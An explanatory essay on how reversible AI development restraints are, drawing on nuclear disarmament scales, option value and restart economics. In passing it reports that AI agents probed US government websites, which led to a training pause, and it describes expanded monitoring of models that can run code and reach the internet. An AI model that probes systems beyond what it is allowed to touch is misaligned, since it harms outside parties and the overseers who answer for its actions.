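# How reversible are restraints on AI development? Time, cost, third parties and lost know-how

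## What does it mean to reverse a restraint on AI development?

A restraint is a deliberate decision to develop or deploy less AI than one could. For example, a company might finish a model but keep it from customers, or a government might forbid new data centers for a year. Reversing a restraint means regaining the capacity it suspended, which is easier for some restraints than for others. A company or state that doubts it can undo a restraint has a reason not to adopt it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that work on such agreements has focused on the limits and paid little attention to how they would loosen or end, and that some people see this as a barrier to reaching an agreement.

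The measures act at different points in the making of an AI system. Computing power, or compute, is the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers need to build and run AI; "compute" can also mean the number of calculations a job takes. A data center is a large collection of networked, high-power computers that supplies compute. During training, a model learns from data through repeated adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Release makes a trained model available for other people to use. These definitions follow *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

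### The four measures and who imposes them

A release pause withholds or withdraws a trained model from users while the developer keeps it. For example, a company might finish a model, find in testing that it helps novices break into computer networks, and leave it on its own servers. This works only if nobody else has a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a developer has published the weights for download, nobody can recall them.

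A training cap limits the computing power that a developer may use in a training run. Finke's paper assumes a treaty that sets such a cap. Finke expects models to keep improving even if the cap is lower than what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms also contribute. A training pause stops runs altogether. In 2026, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

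A construction halt stops work on planned or half-finished data centers. New York State decided in July 2026 to block large new data centers for up to a year. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) gives the environment and the energy grid as the reasons. The moratorium still counts as a restraint on AI development, because that depends on what a measure stops, whatever its motive.

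Market exit means ending sales or service in a country or to a class of customers. Unlike a release pause, which applies to a particular model, an exit applies to particular buyers, though one order can amount to both. For example, under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. For a company with a single product, complying would come close to leaving the European market.

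A company can impose any of these measures on itself. Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic and writes on the subject in a personal capacity, calls this individual restraint, as distinct from collective restraint, in which several parties slow down because of dealings with each other or with an outside authority. Governments can order all four measures within their territory and can use export controls to push their own companies out of foreign markets. Some of these governments are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most US states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause data center construction. Under a treaty, states take on obligations that they then have to impose on their companies.

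Developers can also agree to a restraint by private contract, an option between one company acting alone and a state imposing a rule. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. It describes versions based on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, and law. The version determines who can end the pause. Under public pressure, each developer decides for itself when to resume. Under a contract, the developers decide together, and in the other versions the auditor or the regulator decides.

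### Condition, lifting and restoration

Many restraints come with a resumption condition, a requirement that someone must meet before the restraint ends. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI attached one to a later training pause in September 2026, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Lifting a restraint means deciding to end it, and restoration means recovering the suspended capacity after that decision.

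The condition for lifting a restraint can be stricter than the test that triggered it. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a model that failed a set of safety tests might have to pass a harder and more varied set before work on it resumes. A restraint can also be lifted in steps. Finke imagines a treaty that raises its cap gradually, and distinguishes a relaxation condition, which permits the next increase, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Raising the cap far enough has the same effect as termination.

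A stoppage therefore has three parts: the time it takes to meet the condition for lifting (W), any further delay before the decision to lift (L), and the time from lifting until the capacity is back (R). The whole interruption lasts W + L + R, but only R measures how quickly the restraint can be undone. One company might spend two years developing a safeguard and have its machines running three days after lifting. Another might stop for two weeks and then need five months to replace the engineers who left. The second restraint was harder to reverse even though the first interruption lasted much longer, so comparing their total lengths would be misleading.

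*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of its summer 2026 restrictions, gives an example in which these parts can be distinguished. After a security incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, safer way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then went through the remaining work item by item. Some of that work resumed under the new controls, but a significant share was still waiting in mid-August for the move to more secure systems. That wait counts mostly as W. The parts can be hard to tell apart, since engineers rebuilding a cluster may repair old capacity and add a new safeguard in the same week. A workable rule is to count work that brings back what existed before as restoration, and work that adds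 something new as meeting the condition.

New safeguards can also keep using resources after the restart. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A developer in that position can have all its chips running again and still get less research out of them than before.

A long gap in training need not slow a restart. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a study of training on machines that are available only part of the time, contains a short proof about interrupted runs. Each training step depends on the current weights, a running average of recent adjustments, the step size and the next batch of data. If the developer saves the complete state, and the step-size schedule counts only active training time, the first step after the gap follows the same rule from the same starting point as it would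 have without the gap. According to the paper, the only difference is the random order in which the data arrive. The proof does not depend on the length of the gap, so a file saved for two years works as well as one saved overnight. However, the proof covers only the mathematics of the run. Staff may have left and the chips may be busy with other work, so a claim that a long pause slowed restoration needs evidence about such practical obstacles.

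### Restored to what?

People who argue about whether a restraint on AI development is reversible often have different ideas of what must be restored. The least demanding standard is that the developer can again do what it could do on the day it stopped, at the same pace. A more demanding standard is that it reaches the level it would have reached by now if the old trend had continued. A developer may also want to regain its old lead over rivals.

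Take an invented developer, Alder, whose best model scores 100 on some index of capability and which adds one point a month. Its only rival, Birch, scores 94 and also adds one point a month, so Alder is six points ahead. Alder stops all training for 12 months and Birch carries on. When Alder lifts the measure it has kept its model, chips and staff, and within a few days it is adding one point a month again. (The few days are left out of the figures.)

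| Target | What it requires at month 12 | What Alder has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level | 100 points, growing by 1 a month | 100 points, growing by 1 a month | Fully restored |
| Old trend | 112 points | 100 points | 12 points short |
| Old lead | 6 points ahead of Birch | 6 points behind Birch | 12 points short |

At an unchanged pace, Alder never makes up either shortfall. If it could double its pace, it would be back on its old trend and six points ahead again after another 12 months. If both companies had stopped for the year, Alder would have met only one of the two harder targets, because it would still lead by six points but would be 12 points below its trend. Keeping the lead is a large part of the appeal of collective restraint for a developer that cares mainly about its position.

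The steady pace is a simplification, because developers keep acquiring chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. The laboratory loses a fixed amount of research capacity, which it must make up before reaching each later milestone, but its additional chips let it do so faster as time passes. If research capacity doubles every year, the total accumulated after t years is 2^t − 1 in suitable units. A pause lasting the whole first year removes one unit. A milestone that needs one unit, originally due at month 12, now arrives when 2^t − 2 = 1, which is month 19. A milestone due at month 24 arrives about four months late, and one due at month 36 about two months late. Under the paper's assumptions, the laboratory therefore approaches its old trend without quite reaching it. A construction halt during the pause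 would weaken this effect, since fewer new chips would be waiting.

How much of a lead a stop uses up depends on catch-up time, the time a rival would need to match the capability of a developer that has stopped. Birch needs six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives 12 months for a rival that starts six months behind, because in its model the rival learns partly from the leader and has less to learn from it as the gap narrows.

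Reversing a restraint does not always have to mean regaining the developer's old lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down and uses its lead to do safety work without falling behind, from dropping out of the race, where it accepts that it will fall behind. If a developer has used up its lead on safety work, it would be odd to call the restraint irreversible because the lead is gone.

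The same targets apply outside training. A company that returns to a country after two years might regain its old level of revenue but remain below its old trend because the market has doubled, and it might find a competitor in first place. People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about whether the exit was reversible.

### The four axes

Time to restore is the time, in days, months or years, between lifting the restraint and regaining the target capacity. It is R in the earlier formula. For the harder targets it may be infinite, as it is for Alder at its unchanged pace.

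Cost to restore is the money needed to regain the target capacity. It excludes income lost during the restraint, which may be large but is not part of the bill for getting the machines running again. It should be reported alongside the holding cost, which is the spending needed during the restraint to keep restoration quick, most easily given in dollars per month. A developer that keeps idle chips and pays engineers with little to do has a high holding cost and probably a low cost to restore. One that sells the chips and lets the engineers go has a low holding cost and probably a high cost to restore, so either figure alone can make a restraint look cheap. Developers can reduce the holding cost by planning ahead, for instance by lining up other projects to use the idle machines, a suggestion Alaga and Schuett repeat from earlier work.

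Third-party dependence is the extent to which restoration depends on other parties' consent, supplies or business. A regulator may have to grant a permit, a manufacturer may have to deliver chips, and former customers may have to come back. This axis has no natural unit, and the evidence supports a scale of only about three steps. Dependence is low if the party can restore the capacity alone or with suppliers it could easily replace. It is medium if the party needs outsiders who are hard to replace but have little reason to refuse, and high if at least one outsider can block restoration and might want to.

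Tacit capacity is skill that people and teams have not fully written down and that fades without practice. Unlike a saved model, engineers' experience of what to do when a large training run goes wrong can fade, especially if they take other jobs. The loss by the time a measure is lifted is low if the people who did the work are still there and in practice, medium if some remain and can teach the others, and high if newcomers have to work it out again from incomplete records. Lost skill also makes restoration slower and more expensive, so this criterion overlaps with time and cost, which makes the measures harder to rank.

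A measure can be scored on these axes only if we know how long it lasted and how much it covered. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one kind of training on one group of models, and smaller runs continued, so the company's engineers stayed in practice. A five-year halt to all training would be the same type of measure but would affect staff very differently. Scope also matters for buildings. New York's moratorium applies to sites drawing 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*), so a developer can still build smaller sites there or large ones in another state. A national halt on sites of every size would leave construction crews and equipment makers with no data centre work to move to, and some would go into other business. The scores can also change abruptly with time. If a building permit lapses after 12 months without work, a 13-month halt may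 be far harder to undo than an 11-month one.

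## How have arms control and decision theory graded reversibility?

Specialists in nuclear disarmament have argued about reversibility since the 1990s, and most now treat it as a matter of degree. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, commits its members to work towards disarmament but does not mention irreversibility. According to a working paper for the NPT Review Conference, the word first appeared in an agreed final document in 2000, when the treaty's members included it among 13 practical steps towards disarmament without defining it.

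### Why a yes-or-no answer does not work

In ordinary English, an irreversible step is one that nobody can undo. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London treaty-verification organisation VERTIC, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) argued that this meaning does not suit disarmament because no measure would meet it. A state that has scrapped its last bomb still has physicists, and it may have reactors and the plants that make their fuel. If its leaders later want to rearm and are willing to pay, they can. A pre-meeting paper from Wilton Park (2023), a British conference centre for diplomats, makes the same point and adds that the spread of civilian nuclear power will preserve much of the infrastructure needed to rearm.

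A yes-or-no test would therefore count every measure as reversible, from taking warheads off missiles to demolishing every reactor in the country. Yet a state could put the warheads back within days, while it might need a decade to rebuild its nuclear industry. Cliff and colleagues instead asked how costly and difficult rearmament would be. They took the idea from the law professor Cass Sunstein, who had applied it to environmental and public health damage.

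Nuclear inspectors had already faced a smaller version of this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons, can stop tracking material that is "practically irrecoverable". *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) recounts that consultants met in 1989 to turn this phrase into technical criteria but failed. They could not settle when recovery becomes uneconomic, or how to allow for the very different amounts of plutonium in different kinds of waste.

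### Five levels of disarmament

Cliff and colleagues graded reversibility on a five-level scale. The scale is based mainly on fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that produces a nuclear explosion, because obtaining it is the hardest part of making a bomb. Weapon makers shape this material into a pit, the core of a warhead. Enrichment plants can concentrate uranium until it is usable in a weapon, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

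| Level | What the state gives up | What it must do to rearm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembled warheads, and production of fissile material for weapons | Put stored pits back into warheads |
| 2 | Also the pits | Make new pits from material it still holds |
| 3 | Also its stocks of weapons-usable material, with inspectors monitoring all nuclear sites | Produce new material, despite the inspectors |
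| 4 | Also all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones | Build such plants before producing any material |
| 5 | Also every other nuclear facility, including reactors | Rebuild the whole industry |

Cliff and colleagues think an industrial state at level 5 would need several years, possibly about a decade, to rearm. They infer this from how long the existing nuclear powers took to build their first weapons, since no state with a large arsenal has disarmed so completely.

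Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A state at level 4 must do all the rebuilding required at level 3 and also build plants, so level 4 cannot be easier to reverse than level 3, however one weighs time against money. The four AI measures do not nest in this way. A company can halt construction without pausing its releases, so listing what each measure stops is not enough to rank the two by reversibility.

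The effect of a step also depends on what else the state has. Closing the factory that makes pits barely delays a state with hundreds of pits in storage, but it seriously sets back one that has fissile material and no pits. Cliff and colleagues show this by applying their levels to invented countries. One, a developing country, would have to import high-precision equipment to enrich uranium, so losing its reprocessing plant would hurt it more than a similar loss would hurt a rich industrial state.

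A measure can be quick to impose and slow to undo. The study describes "pit-stuffing", in which technicians feed steel wire through a small tube into a hollow pit until the pit can no longer explode. In principle, they could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks. To make one work again, they would have to take the warhead apart, cut the pit open, remove the wire and remanufacture the pit. Neglect can also make a measure hard to undo, even if nobody intends it. When North Korea froze work at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, it left a fuel plant there without maintenance, and the plant fell into considerable disrepair.

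### How much irreversibility is enough?

Because irreversibility is a matter of degree, someone has to decide how much is enough. In 2018 a working group of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which includes states with and without nuclear weapons, proposed aiming for "adequate irreversibility". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, contrasts this with total irreversibility, a permanent guarantee that no process can deliver. Mayhew and colleagues report that the working group judged irreversibility by how costly, difficult and slow rebuilding would be, and by how likely other states would be to notice it.

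Parties to a treaty can disagree about how difficult a restraint must be to reverse. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each side convert nuclear bombers to carry only conventional weapons, provided that the other side was satisfied with the conversion. Mayhew and colleagues recount that Russia was never satisfied with the American conversions because it thought the United States could reverse them with some time and effort. The two governments still carried out the treaty.

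Some specialists doubt that the concept of irreversibility is worth the effort. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* objects that it has taken on "an all but totemic importance" among supporters of disarmament. Others worry that the search for a definition takes effort away from disarmament itself. Mayhew and colleagues partly agree. They see diminishing returns in further debate about a general definition, and they expect the parties to each treaty to define the word when they negotiate.

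### A weapons complex comes apart in pieces

Ritchie starts from the observation that a state has to keep working to remain a nuclear power. It must fund programmes, train recruits, refurbish weapons and persuade politicians that all this is necessary. He divides what it holds together into four kinds of element:

- materials, such as warheads, factories and tools
- competences, meaning the know-how to use them
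- meanings, the beliefs and motives that make the weapons seem worth having
- institutions, the organisations and routines through which people do the work

These elements can separate. Some then disappear, while others lie dormant or become part of something else, as when an enrichment plant switches to making fuel for power stations. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which people have stopped making or using a technology but its elements remain, and strong decline, in which the elements have decayed or disappeared. Recovery can be straightforward after weak decline but is very hard, though possible, after strong decline.

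His main example is the United States in the 1990s, when all four elements weakened although the government meant to keep a large arsenal. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main reason for the weapons. The Department of Defense merged its nuclear agency into a new body that had nuclear weapons as one of four missions, and ambitious officers had less reason to choose a nuclear career. The weapons laboratories had trouble finding senior staff. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado closed amid safety and environmental problems, which ended production of the W-88 warhead. Relocating the plant's capabilities was estimated at the time to take at least 12 years. Congress became alarmed, and the government spent heavily to rebuild the weapons complex.

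The episode is good evidence that the elements can weaken separately and without a plan, but weaker evidence about strong decline, because the government stepped in before the whole complex reached that point. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed.

The time needed to restore a capacity depends mostly on its slowest element. A government can reverse a budget cut in a year, but that does little good if restoring the factory takes 12 years.

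Ritchie also separates capacity from intent. Capacity means the materials, expertise, infrastructure and other resources needed to reverse disarmament. Intent means the political will to do it, which depends on what people believe about the weapons. A state can have the capacity without any intent. Britain, for example, could find the resources to bring back slavery or chemical warfare, but Ritchie argues that the social change needed to make either acceptable again is hard to imagine.

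For AI, intent mainly affects whether and when someone lifts a restraint, and capacity determines how fast restoration goes afterwards. The four axes used here measure capacity, though third-party dependence also includes outsiders' intent. A prediction that a pause on AI training will become permanent because the public will turn against the technology is a claim about intent, so evidence about idle chips or lost staff would not settle it.

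### Nine steps and the time to reverse them

Mayhew and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), went beyond the five levels and estimated how long a state would need to reverse particular steps. They define rearmament as producing at least ten weapons, unless they say otherwise. They also considered how hard it would be for other states to verify each step.

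| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Time to reverse, or time added to rearmament | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads and disable delivery systems | Limited | Fairly easy to reverse; no figure | Satellites could detect a large reversal; checking converted missiles and aircraft is highly intrusive |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | Technically easy; no figure | Monitoring would expose misuse, but storage sites are highly secret |
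| Destroy pits | Moderate | Years; months to a year if the factory still works | Inspectors must confirm destruction without seeing weapon designs |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years | A secret programme might escape detection |
| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years | Inspection on site, then long-term monitoring |
| Make fissile material unusable in weapons | Significant | At least two to five years | Russia and the United States have done this for uranium under monitoring; plutonium is harder |
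| Destroy or disable military plants for fissile material | Significant | About five years, less with a large civilian industry | Converted plants need continuing safeguards |
| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No figure | Difficult and not fully reliable |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants | Significant | Five to ten years, perhaps longer | Easy at known sites, very hard across a whole country |

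The figures are expert judgments, and there is no completed case to check them against. Adam Bernstein, one of the three authors, who spent his career at American weapons laboratories, did the technical analysis. The grades are also coarse. "Significant" covers a step that adds two years, a step that adds ten, and closing design laboratories, for which there is no figure.

The times needed to reverse each step cannot be added together, because the steps interact. A state that destroys its plutonium pits but keeps the factory that makes them could produce a fair number of new pits within months or a year. If it has destroyed the factory too, it needs several years. A training pause and a construction halt interact in a similar way.

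Ending funding for design laboratories would be hard to reverse but also hard to verify, because universities and private companies would go on doing related work. Destroying all enrichment and reprocessing plants would be hard to reverse and easy to verify, but Mayhew and colleagues expect countries that rely on nuclear power to refuse.

The VCDNP held 16 off-the-record interviews with officials and ran an anonymous survey of governments. Three of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers took part, along with 14 states without nuclear weapons. Nearly all regarded disarmament as a process rather than a fixed end state and thought absolute irreversibility technically impossible. Both groups mostly wanted legally binding treaties with verification, and no state without nuclear weapons would accept anything less for the destruction of weapons-related enrichment and reprocessing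 plants. Most respondents doubted that a political declaration could assure others that a state was not rebuilding its military plants, though one nuclear power thought it could. Because only three nuclear powers answered, one changed reply would shift a third of that group, so the survey shows where governments disagree more reliably than how many hold each view.

One nuclear power remarked that a change of national policy could reverse any method of removing fissile material from weapons programmes. This is Ritchie's point about intent, and it explains why longer restoration times alone do not satisfy other governments.

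### The value of keeping a choice open

Decision theorists, by contrast, asked how people should choose when they expect to learn more later, and they mostly counted ease of reversal as an advantage.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology early on, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing options that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it at little expense. The nuclear scales do not grade how easily a mistake can be discovered. Discovery could be the hardest part for an AI developer, because a company that pauses training may never learn whether the model it did not build would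 have been dangerous.

*Revocability and Reversibility in Societal Decision-Making* (Aviel Verbruggen, 2013) distinguishes revoking a decision from reversing its effects. A government can revoke a ban in an afternoon, but the industry may take years to return. In the same way, lifting a restraint on AI development is different from restoring the capacity lost under it.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why a choice that can still be changed later has extra value. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. A planner who averages over the possible futures and then decides as if no new information will arrive overvalues development, because they ignore the chance to learn something and act on it.

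A two-period example shows the effect. Alder, the invented developer from earlier, has a finished model and could publish its weights, which nobody could then recall. The model would bring benefits worth 10 units in the first period. At the end of that period, researchers will learn whether it helps attackers, and there is a one-half chance that it does. If it is harmless, its use in the second period is worth 30. If it helps attackers and is in circulation, the second period brings a loss of 40.

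| Policy | First period | Second period if harmless | Second period if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 30 | −40 | 5 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold, then publish if harmless | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Offer it from Alder's own servers, withdraw if harmful | 10 | 30 | 0 | 25 |

If Alder compares only the top two policies, it will publish, since 5 is more than 0. But withholding the model and deciding later is worth 15. All of that value, which economists call quasi-option value, comes from being able to act on what the researchers find.

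Now suppose that ending the restraint reduces Alder's payoff by c units, because it has let staff and equipment go. Alder ends the restraint only if the model proves harmless, so waiting is worth ½ × (30 − c), or 15 − c/2. At c = 20 this equals 5, the value of publishing at once. Above that, Alder does better by publishing immediately, despite an even chance of serious harm. A restraint that is hard to undo can therefore push a developer towards publishing, which is irreversible.

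By the same arithmetic, a holding cost is worth paying if it is smaller than the saving in restoration cost multiplied by the probability of lifting the restraint. If c is 16, waiting is worth 7. Suppose Alder can lower c to 4 by spending 3 units in the first period on keeping its team together. Waiting is then worth 15 − 2 − 3 = 10. A developer should therefore spend more on staying ready if it is more likely to resume.

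If restoration costs nothing but a third party refuses permission with probability q, waiting is worth 15 × (1 − q), which falls to 5 when q is two thirds. If q is higher, Alder would rather publish now than depend on the third party.

The example also assumes that researchers learn about the danger while the model is withheld. If only widespread use would reveal the harm, Alder learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth no more than withholding the model for good. The best policy in the table is a release that Alder can withdraw. Option value therefore supports whichever choice is easier to undo, which is sometimes the less restrained one.

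### What a single scale hides

"Cost and difficulty" combines factors, such as time and money, that can move in opposite directions. Suppose one restraint takes a month and $500 million to undo, while another takes 18 months and $20 million. A rich company in a close race would find the first easier to reverse, and a small company with little cash would find the second easier. A single score would reflect only one of these rankings, and readers couldn't tell from the score why that ranking was used.

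The time and money needed to restore a capacity also depend on each other. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took about four years although it began with almost no nuclear infrastructure or prior knowledge. It was an all-out national effort. An estimate of the time to restore a capacity is therefore more useful if it states the level of spending it assumes.

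A single score also hides dependence on outsiders. Libya lacked the expertise to build a bomb and turned to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Cliff and colleagues place Libya near the hard-to-reverse end of their scale, grouping together its limited industry, raw materials and knowledge. But a lack of willing suppliers calls for a different remedy than a lack of money, because a rich government may still find that nobody will sell.

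### Where nuclear disarmament is a poor guide to AI

People who want nuclear disarmament usually want reversal to be hard, but a company or state that restrains its AI work before others do may want reversal to be easy, in case its rivals carry on. Reversing the nuclear scale, so that restraints rank higher when they are easier to undo, addresses part of this difference, though other parties to an agreement may still prefer a restraint that is hard to undo.

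Some nuclear thinkers have also seen advantages in making disarmament easy to reverse. Cliff and colleagues describe the writer Jonathan Schell's proposal that disarmed states keep the means to rebuild weapons quickly, so that each would know that if it cheated, others would rearm too. Critics replied that permitted weapons work would hide forbidden work, and that states might rush to rearm in a crisis.

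Nuclear states and AI developers may also want to restore different things. A state that rebuilds an old design has a working nuclear weapon, and ten of them could matter a great deal in a world without any others. An AI developer may instead want to return to its old trend or regain its lead. Nuclear estimates of restoration time cover the return to an old level of capability, so they are little help in estimating how long either would take.

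The closest nuclear parallel to a cautious AI pause is probably the American halt to explosive nuclear testing. The United States last tested a weapon in 1992, and the next year President Clinton ordered the government to stay ready to test again within 24 to 36 months. Ritchie reports that by 2017 the Department of Energy was planning for 6 to 10 months for a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. The time to restore testing thus varied at least sixfold depending on the kind of test. These plans may have been optimistic, since a 2021 review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the required times, partly because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was no longer in use.

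## How long does restoration take, and what does it cost?

Restoring a stopped activity usually involves several jobs, some of which cannot begin until others are finished. Restoration therefore takes as long as the longest chain of dependent jobs, which project planners call the critical path.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, stopped training for 18 months, rented out its chips and laid off some engineers. When it lifts the pause, it has four tasks.

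| Job | Duration | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Get the chips back from the tenant | 3 months | At once |
| Hire engineers | 4 months | At once |
| Set up and test the cluster | 2 months | When the chips are back |
| Make trial runs | 1 month | When the cluster works and the engineers have arrived |

The durations add up to ten months, but Alder can hire while it waits for the chips. The chips, the cluster and the trial runs take six months in sequence, and hiring followed by the trial runs takes five, so Alder needs six months. Hiring is the longest single job, but faster hiring would not bring the restart forward, because the restart date depends only on the longest sequence.

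Getting the chips back a month early would save a month, but getting them back two months early would save no more, because hiring would then delay the trial runs.

Uncertainty makes the expected time longer. Suppose hiring is equally likely to take two months or six, so that it still takes four on average. If it takes two, Alder restarts after six months, because it has to wait for the cluster. If it takes six, Alder restarts after seven. The average is six and a half months, but a plan based on each job's average length gives six. Such estimates tend to be too low, and the error grows with the number of chains that have to finish together.

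### Breakout time

Arms-control negotiators sometimes build a restoration time into an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was designed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. Breakout time was the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits, not counting the work of turning the uranium into a weapon. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months.

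The negotiators could aim for a particular breakout time because enrichment is fairly predictable. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges supplied a little under one unit a year. The deal let Iran enrich with about 5,000 of them, which gives a breakout time of roughly a year. Uranium that Iran had already partly enriched would have shortened that time, so the deal also capped that stock at 300 kilograms. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits. By February 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

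A proposal from September 2026 would define a pause on AI development in the same way. Regulators would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build a dangerous AI, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The aim is a true breakout time of at least one year, so that governments can react, and the rest is a margin for error. The margin is large because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. A better AI model can help researchers build the next one, whereas half a bomb's worth of uranium does not help anyone enrich the other half.

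Regulators could lengthen the breakout time in two main ways. They could limit the number of chips any one organisation holds, or lower the permitted level of capability, which might mean ordering developers to destroy the weights of their best models. The author expects that regulators would need to tighten the limits if someone leaked a more efficient training method.

Breakout time is how long a developer would take to reach a dangerous level of capability, while time to restore is how long it would take to return to its old level and pace. Suppose a pause freezes Alder at 100 points, danger begins at 124, and Alder would gain one point a month if it trained. Its breakout time is 24 months. But if Alder keeps its model, chips and staff, it can be back at its old level and pace within days of the pause being lifted. A pause can therefore be easy to reverse even when breakout time is long.

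The two aims conflict if danger begins at a lower level. Suppose it begins at 112 points and regulators still want a breakout time of 24 months. They could make Alder destroy its newest models and go back to 88 points, but once the restraint was lifted, Alder would need a year at its old pace to regain its old level. They could instead take away half its chips. If that halves its pace, the breakout time doubles to 24 months, but once the restraint is lifted, Alder must obtain more chips before it can train as fast as it used to.

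All of these numbers depend on estimates that nobody has yet made well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among its open research questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability.

### Readiness to resume nuclear tests

The American target for how quickly nuclear testing could resume changed during the halt in testing. In 2002 the Department of Energy's inspector general warned that the department might miss even the original target of 24 to 36 months. In 2003 Congress told the department to be able to test on 18 months' notice by October 2006. The department later returned to a target of 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test.

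The department's shortest planning figure, 6 to 10 months for a simple test, depends on waivers and simplified procedures, so part of the time saved comes from relaxing rules that would otherwise delay the test. A government in a hurry to end an AI restraint could also relax permit requirements or safety reviews, but that might remove the safeguards that made it willing to lift the restraint.

The main target was the same in 2017 as in 1993, despite the loss of staff and equipment in between. The figure is a planning requirement that nobody has tested. An AI developer can test its own readiness more easily. For example, if the terms of a pause allow it, its staff could restart a small training run every few months and record how long the restart takes.

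### Restart spending, holding cost and lost income

"The cost of a pause" can mean three different sums. Suppose Alder stops for a year. It forgoes $300 million in profit, spends $120 million keeping idle staff and machines ready, and spends another $60 million restarting. The total cost is $480 million, the cost to restore is $60 million, and the holding cost is $10 million a month.

All three sums matter when Alder decides whether to pause. By the time it decides whether to resume, it can't recover the lost profit or the holding cost, so it has to weigh only the $60 million against what training will bring in. Losses from the pause are a reason not to resume only if they have left a company short of cash.

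### Why a stopped activity can stay stopped

A developer may choose not to resume even after the reason for stopping is gone. The economist Avinash Dixit explained why in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), a paper on when firms should enter and leave a market.

Suppose an activity costs w a year to run and K to restart, and the interest rate is r. Money borrowed for the restart costs rK a year in interest, so restarting is profitable only if the activity brings in more than w + rK a year. A company that never stopped does not have to pay K, so it carries on as long as income exceeds w. If income is between w and w + rK, a company that has stopped will not restart, even though it would have carried on if it had never stopped.

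For example, Alder's training programme might cost $500 million a year to run and bring in $550 million. Restarting it would cost $1 billion, and Alder borrows at 10%. Without a restraint, Alder would keep training and make a profit of $50 million a year. If a regulator makes it stop for a year and it loses its staff and equipment, it would need an income of $600 million a year to justify restarting, enough to cover running costs and $100 million in interest. It would still expect only $550 million, so it would not restart.

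The threshold rises further, to $850 million, if the equipment Alder buys with the $1 billion loses a quarter of its value each year, because Alder then has to cover that loss as well as the interest. This could matter a good deal for AI, since chips become outdated quickly.

Dixit's main result is that uncertainty makes companies slower both to restart and to leave. If income may fall after a restart, a company that waits can avoid spending K for nothing. This is the same kind of option value that Arrow and Fisher found in leaving land undeveloped. In one example, w is 1, K is 4, the interest rate is 2.5%, and income fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10% a year. The simple threshold is 1.1, but the company should wait until income reaches about 1.47. A company already in business should stay until income falls to about 0.77, even though it loses money below 1, because leaving would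 mean paying K again if conditions improved.

| | Leave when income falls below | Restart when income rises above |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| With uncertainty | 0.77 | 1.47 |

A government that lifts a ban therefore cannot assume that companies will return, even if the ban was their only reason for leaving. However, the model may overstate how long AI developers would wait, because it includes no rivals that could take the opportunity first. A developer in a close race may lose its position by waiting. The model also keeps K constant while the company is idle, but in practice K often grows.

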